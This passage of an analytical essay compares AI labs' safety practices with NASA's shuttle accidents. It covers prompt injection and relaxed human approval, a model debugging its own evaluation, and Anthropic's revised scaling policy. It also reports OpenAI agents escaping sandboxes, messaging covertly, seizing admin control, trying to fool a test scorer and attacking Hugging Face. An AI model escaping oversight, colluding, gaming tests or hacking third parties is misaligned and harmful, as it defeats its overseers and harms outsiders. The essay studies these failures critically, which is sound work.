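Johann Rehberger makes a narrower argument that is easier to check because it concerns a specific practice. He wrote about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI model processes, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes his argument that companies increasingly let models take consequential actions based on untrusted text. Usually nothing goes wrong, so over time they relax or skip human checks because "it worked last time." Rehberger thinks they are mistaking the absence of a successful attack for good security.

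This is probably the closest match to the O-rings. The fault is known, nobody has fully fixed it, and the safeguard people give up, human approval of the model's actions, is easy to identify. Past success is an even worse guide here than it was at NASA, because attackers may leave a system alone until it controls something worth stealing. Willison worries that nobody will care until a case of real economic harm makes headlines. To confirm the drift at a particular company, a critic would need to know when it removed its approval steps and whether it had any better reason than a lack of incidents so far.

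The other argument concerns Anthropic's use of Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the model's own evaluation. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* compares this to the O-rings because in both cases, it argues, the organization documented a risk and then relabeled it as acceptable. According to the essay, Anthropic called the practice a risk "we are actively monitoring," applied no formal protocol and had nobody independently verify the affected parts. The essay gives no source for the last two claims, and the lack of any mention in a system card would not show that nobody checked.

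Letting Opus 4.6 work on its own tests is worrying even if Anthropic did check the code, but one disclosed instance is at most the beginning of normalization. NASA's engineers also documented the first O-ring erosion. The harm came later, as they used each accepted case to justify the next. The parallel would be much stronger if Anthropic kept letting models work on their own tests and cited Opus 4.6 as a reason not to worry.

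### Deviance from what?

Normalization of deviance requires a standard to deviate from. NASA had a written requirement that the shuttle's external tank not shed debris, so anyone could later see that the agency had tolerated a violation. AI labs often have no comparable specification. Barkett and colleagues argue that when an industry has no mature standard, whatever companies do becomes the standard. That may make AI more dangerous, but it also makes it harder to prove that a lab has deviated.

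NASA also wrote its own standards and sometimes changed them, so the contrast is smaller than it seems. Feynman found an example in the shuttle's main engines, where turbine blades kept cracking. The US aviation regulator counted a cracked blade as a failure, but NASA's program came to count only a blade that had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. A standard is useful to outsiders if an organization writes it before the results come in and doesn't change it afterward. A lab's safety framework could be such a standard, and any revision to it would deserve the same suspicion as NASA's redefinition of failure.

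Feynman compared shuttle launches with Russian roulette, writing that surviving the first shot "is little comfort for the next." The Columbia board objected that the comparison was "only possible in hindsight." Someone playing roulette knows that the next shot may kill, and NASA's people did not see their decisions that way. The board was right about most managers, but Feynman's point is true whether or not the player knows the gun is loaded.

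At least one engineer saw the danger before the Challenger accident. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol wrote that if the nozzle damage happened in a joint between booster segments, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and that he feared losing a flight. Judging the decisions about Columbia's foam relies more on hindsight, because the board found no similar record of growing concern. Critics of AI labs have a harder task than either group of investigators, because they have to identify the dangerous practice before they know which one, if any, will cause a disaster.

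### A test for drift, and Anthropic's revised policy

Barkett and colleagues propose a partial way around this. They would collect successive versions of the labs' safety policies and compare the timing of each change with safety findings and competitors' moves. If a lab is learning, its policy changes should follow new safety evidence, and its capability thresholds should become more precise or stricter. If it is drifting, the changes should follow competitive events, the language should become more permissive, and clauses that allow for competitors' behavior should become entrenched.

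The test can be applied to Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, set out numbered AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. It committed Anthropic to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind. According to *What the Apollo programme teaches us*, Anthropic also promised to define level 4 before training models that needed level 3, but had not done so by April 2026, almost a year after Claude Opus 4 triggered level 3.

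In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, dropping the unconditional commitment to pause and separating what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also promised regular public risk reports, some with outside review, and a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic explained that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements by itself. It added that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on.

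By the proposed test, dropping the pause looks more like drift than learning. The language became more permissive, and two of the stated reasons concern what governments and rivals were doing. The difficulty of measuring thresholds is a real lesson about safety, but a developer that can't tell whether it has crossed a threshold would normally want a wider safety margin, and Anthropic instead gave itself more freedom. The risk reports suggest learning, because they gave METR something specific to criticize.

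One weakness of the test is that it counts any response to competitors as drift. Anthropic may be right that stopping alone would achieve little, in which case the old promise was a mistake and dropping it was sensible. It also made the change openly and gave its reasons, whereas normalization in Vaughan's sense works because people do not notice how far they have moved. Feynman's description of NASA's certification rules may fit better. He wrote that "often with apparently logical arguments, the criteria are altered" so that flights can stay on schedule.

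A single revision cannot show which description is right. Stronger evidence would be a lab tightening its rules after a bad finding when its rivals did not, or loosening them each time a rival pulled ahead. Anthropic's training delay in November counts against drift, because no competitor had forced it.

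## How warnings fail to change decisions

Before both shuttle accidents, some engineers saw the danger and warned about it. Nobody ordered them to keep quiet, but their warnings lost force before they could change a decision. Something similar happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, although people at AI labs complain far more publicly than NASA's engineers did.

### The Challenger teleconference

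Thirty-four people in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined a conference call on the evening of January 27, 1986, to discuss the cold forecast for Challenger's launch the next morning. Thiokol's engineers advised waiting for warmer weather. NASA had never reopened an approved risk assessment on the eve of a launch and had no procedure for doing so. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the participants fell back on the habits of their formal reviews, in which engineers were expected to prove their claims with numbers.

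Thiokol's engineers had few numbers to support their concern about the cold. Roger Boisjoly told the group that it was "away from goodness in the current data base," but he could not quantify the danger. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, repeated the arguments Thiokol had used to justify earlier flights and asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?"

Thiokol's managers then asked for a break to talk privately with their engineers. The two groups disagreed, so the managers voted without the engineers. A senior vice president who seldom took part in such discussions told the managers to take off their engineering hats and put on their management hats. The managers came back on the line and recommended launching. A NASA official at Marshall asked whether anyone had anything to add, and nobody spoke.

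Engineers who still objected testified later that the managers' authority had intimidated them. They were also used to handing over their analysis and letting managers decide. Others on the call had useful information but never shared it, because they had not worked on the O-rings recently or because they assumed someone else had better data. The silence at the end was therefore weak evidence of what the 34 people believed. The board faulted the managers for not asking each participant in turn or inviting dissent.

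Thiokol depended on NASA as a customer and did not want to be blamed for a delay. NASA depended on Thiokol's expertise, so once the company changed its advice, Marshall's engineers deferred to the new advice, even though pressure from Marshall had helped produce it.

### The pictures of Columbia's wing

NASA had more than two weeks to think about the foam that hit Columbia, compared with the two and a half hours of the Challenger call. Engineers at four NASA centers began working on the problem without waiting for orders. The Debris Assessment Team, which formed to analyze the strike, had about as many people as the Challenger call.

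Engineers at Kennedy Space Center asked the Defense Department for pictures of the wing. Shuttle managers canceled the request, apologized to the department because the engineers had not used "proper channels," and promised to prevent a repeat. The Debris Assessment Team made its own request through NASA's engineering directorate, which had little influence on the shuttle program. Managers told the team to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for pictures but did not explain how. To prove the need, the team had to show that the damage was dangerous, which it could not do without the pictures.

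Nobody could have met this reversed burden of proof. Thiokol's engineers could at least have tested O-rings in the cold beforehand. They had recognized in 1985 that they needed such data, but the work had low priority because NASA had already classed the risk as acceptable.

Senior managers also heard fewer doubts than the team had. Boeing's analysts estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, although the strike was 400 times outside the model's validated limits. The team reported the result as incomplete and uncertain. The manager who received it took it for a rigorous analysis and left the uncertainties out of a short spoken summary to Linda Ham's mission management team. The engineers had already dropped a slide about their need for better pictures. When Ham asked whether anyone had anything to add, they stayed silent, though they still wanted the pictures.

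Whether managers required evidence for an opinion depended on the rank of the person giving it. One specialist on heat-shielding tiles had an office in the prestigious shuttle program and used his contacts there to persuade managers that the foam was harmless. They took his word even though he lacked the expertise to judge damage to the wing's front panels, which were made of a different material. Engineers at NASA's Langley center had arranged after-hours simulations of emergency landings, but they worked outside the shuttle program, and Ham's team never heard their worries. When reporters later asked the engineers why they had not spoken up, they said that people "need to stick to their expertise."

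### Structural secrecy and the silent safety system

Most of this was what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, in which information is lost without anyone having to hide it. A manager with a full agenda has to summarize, and an engineer should be careful about claims outside their own field, but together these reasonable habits removed the warning. NASA's formal launch reviews worked the same way. Each level received a shorter analysis than the level below it and had to reach a consensus. Everyone responsible then signed, and the Columbia board thought this left no one accountable.

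The idea explains Columbia better than it explains the Challenger call. Mulloy heard the engineers' warning directly and was unconvinced, and Thiokol's managers overruled engineers they had been listening to all evening. Perrow's objection about managers' authority applies most strongly to the Challenger decision, because better communication alone would not have given the engineers a vote.

NASA's safety staff should have provided a second opinion, but nobody thought to invite them to the Challenger call. Safety representatives did attend the meetings about Columbia's wing, but they listened and agreed. The Rogers Commission had called this the "silent safety system," and the Columbia board found it still in place 17 years later. Safety offices got their money from the programs they were supposed to supervise. NASA had also cut their staff, assuming that contractors would take over the work.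 At least one person held three safety jobs at once.

### What OpenAI saw before its agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI tests its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, in isolated environments called sandboxes. Its August 2026 technical report describes how some agents got out. In May, agents in training began leaving one another messages in a shared software service, and by May 26 some had used the service to reach the internet. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access.

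On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. The agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked the service offline, and responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the weakness it had found and resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

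The agents were back on the internet a day later, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the test's automated scorer. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

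The only recorded decision not to stop came in June and concerned the hacking test. The May sightings came from training, so the two signals should not be treated as a single decision to let escaping agents carry on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, writes that a team saw the messages in late May and decided not to pass the news up. OpenAI's account doesn't go that far. But he is right to complain that the account contains almost nothing about what OpenAI's employees were thinking, which is the kind of evidence Vaughan had for Challenger.

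What OpenAI does admit looks a lot like structural secrecy. One team had seen the agents' messages in May, and responders had described the message board in June. Yet in early July the board's existence was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Nobody has produced evidence that anyone hid it from them.

OpenAI concluded that, in hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response." Hindsight is a fairly good defense for the response to the June alert. Staff expect a hacking test to set off security alarms, just as NASA's engineers expected every shuttle flight to come back with faults, so one more alarm was easy to excuse. It is a weaker defense for the decision to restart the tests in July. By July 5 OpenAI knew that agents had seized control of an internal service. It fixed the particular hole they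 had used and restarted the tests two days later, and the agents found another hole.

### The employees' warnings and the firings

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response. The newspaper, which had seen the messages, also reported that outside researchers had found serious security flaws at OpenAI and that the company at first disregarded them. OpenAI said it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems.

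The executives' reply is the closest parallel in the AI record to Mulloy's question about April, because both responded to a safety concern by raising the schedule. The employees were right about the gap in monitoring. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that its monitoring of models' written reasoning had concentrated more on internal coding work than on research such as training and testing. It also says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the emails were about monitoring in general and don't show that the executives knew agents were escaping.

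Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it. Wang, a program manager, was not involved in the investigation. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and objects that "talking to METR was my job." Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied leaking anything. Wang said the stated reason was her access to an executive's email, which the company had given her for recruiting and had failed to remove when she asked.

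OpenAI disputes this. It told NPR that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). One of its research leaders wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

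The firings can't explain why OpenAI did not act on warnings months earlier, but they may discourage staff from giving the next one. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that former colleagues have become "afraid to speak" because conduct that seemed normal a month earlier might now get them fired. The dismissals could have this effect even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three, as long as its staff don't know what those grounds were. NASA's managers sent a similar but milder signal when they apologized for the Kennedy engineers' request for pictures. They objected to the channel the engineers had used and left their concern about the wing unanswered.

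### Does public dissent make the labs different?

Unlike the engineers who worried about Columbia's wing, AI researchers often go to the press. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led a team working on how to control very capable AI, left the company within a day of GPT-4o's release. Leike wrote publicly that OpenAI had given his team far too few resources and had not delivered the computing power it had promised. According to VentureBeat, Daniel Kokotajlo, who also resigned, gave up his vested shares so that he could criticize the company.

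Speaking out was hard partly because of the contracts employees had signed. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* covers a 2024 letter in which current and former staff complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns outside their companies. By July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394. Shuttle engineers probably would not have publicly asked NASA, in their hundreds, to fly less often.

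The labs also publish their own failures. OpenAI disclosed the attack the day after linking it to its agents and released a detailed report five weeks later. Such disclosures make it harder to argue that a company's culture prevents it from acknowledging bad news.

Barkett and colleagues reply that an organization can know about a danger without changing the structures that produce it. The Hugging Face case mostly supports them. The resignations and letters concerned the general direction of AI development, while the decision on June 27 depended on a specific alert that only a few people had seen. After years of public argument about safety, it was still not settled who should hear about such an alert or when a test must stop. People can speak out only about what they know, so an outspoken workforce can exist alongside structural secrecy.

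But public pressure may have changed some decisions. On September 12 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Nobody can say how much the attack, the employees' letter or the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who gave dire warnings about AI each contributed, because all three had happened within about two months by then. NASA also listened more carefully after an accident than before one.

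### Who can stop a launch or a test?

NASA was told repeatedly to make its safety offices independent. After the Apollo fire of 1967, Congress ordered the agency to create separate safety offices, but their funding came through the programs they oversaw. Within weeks of the Rogers Commission's report, NASA opened a headquarters safety office, but it lacked the direct authority the commission wanted, and safety work across the agency still depended on other programs for money. Government auditors said in 1990 that NASA still had no independent and effective safety organization, and a review team repeated the point in 1999. In 2002 a task force proposed giving safety staff one of "three keys" needed to approve a launch, so that they could block it.

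The Columbia board thought the three keys were imperfect but agreed with the principle. It called for an independent authority that could halt preparations for a flight or intervene if something went wrong after launch. Someone with that power could have ordered pictures of Columbia's wing, but independence would not have guaranteed it. A person has to believe there is a problem before using a veto, and NASA's safety staff had come to accept foam strikes along with everyone else.

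The board found that managers had undone many of the changes NASA made to the shuttle program after Challenger. In 1996, ten years after the accident, NASA began handing much of the daily oversight of safety to a contractor. NASA's outside safety panel reviewed the new arrangement that November and found no unacceptable risks. After several close calls, the 1999 review team warned that the shuttle program's ability to manage risk was eroding.

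Outside evaluators of AI have less power than the board wanted for NASA's safety staff. OpenAI chose which dates METR and Redwood Research could investigate and kept the right to remove non-public information, although METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. The agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own handling of the case, so the three investigators could not examine who knew what in May. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It stood by its conclusions, but disclosed that its work depends on good relations with AI companies and that worry about discouraging them from inviting investigators had influenced some of its editorial judgments. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but its dependence resembles that of NASA's safety offices.

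Regulators may not fill the gap either. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the damage, which OpenAI used only internally.

For now, the power to stop a dangerous test lies mostly inside the lab. OpenAI now expects on-call staff to pause an activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert from its monitors is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. A rule like it would probably have stopped the ExploitGym run on June 27, since responders had confirmed that the agents' activity was real.

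NASA officials told the Columbia board that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem," which sounded even stronger than OpenAI's rule, but the board found that this did not reflect reality. OpenAI's rule is at least specific enough to check. If the company published how many severe alerts it receives and how many lead to a pause, outsiders could see whether its staff use the rule when a release is due.
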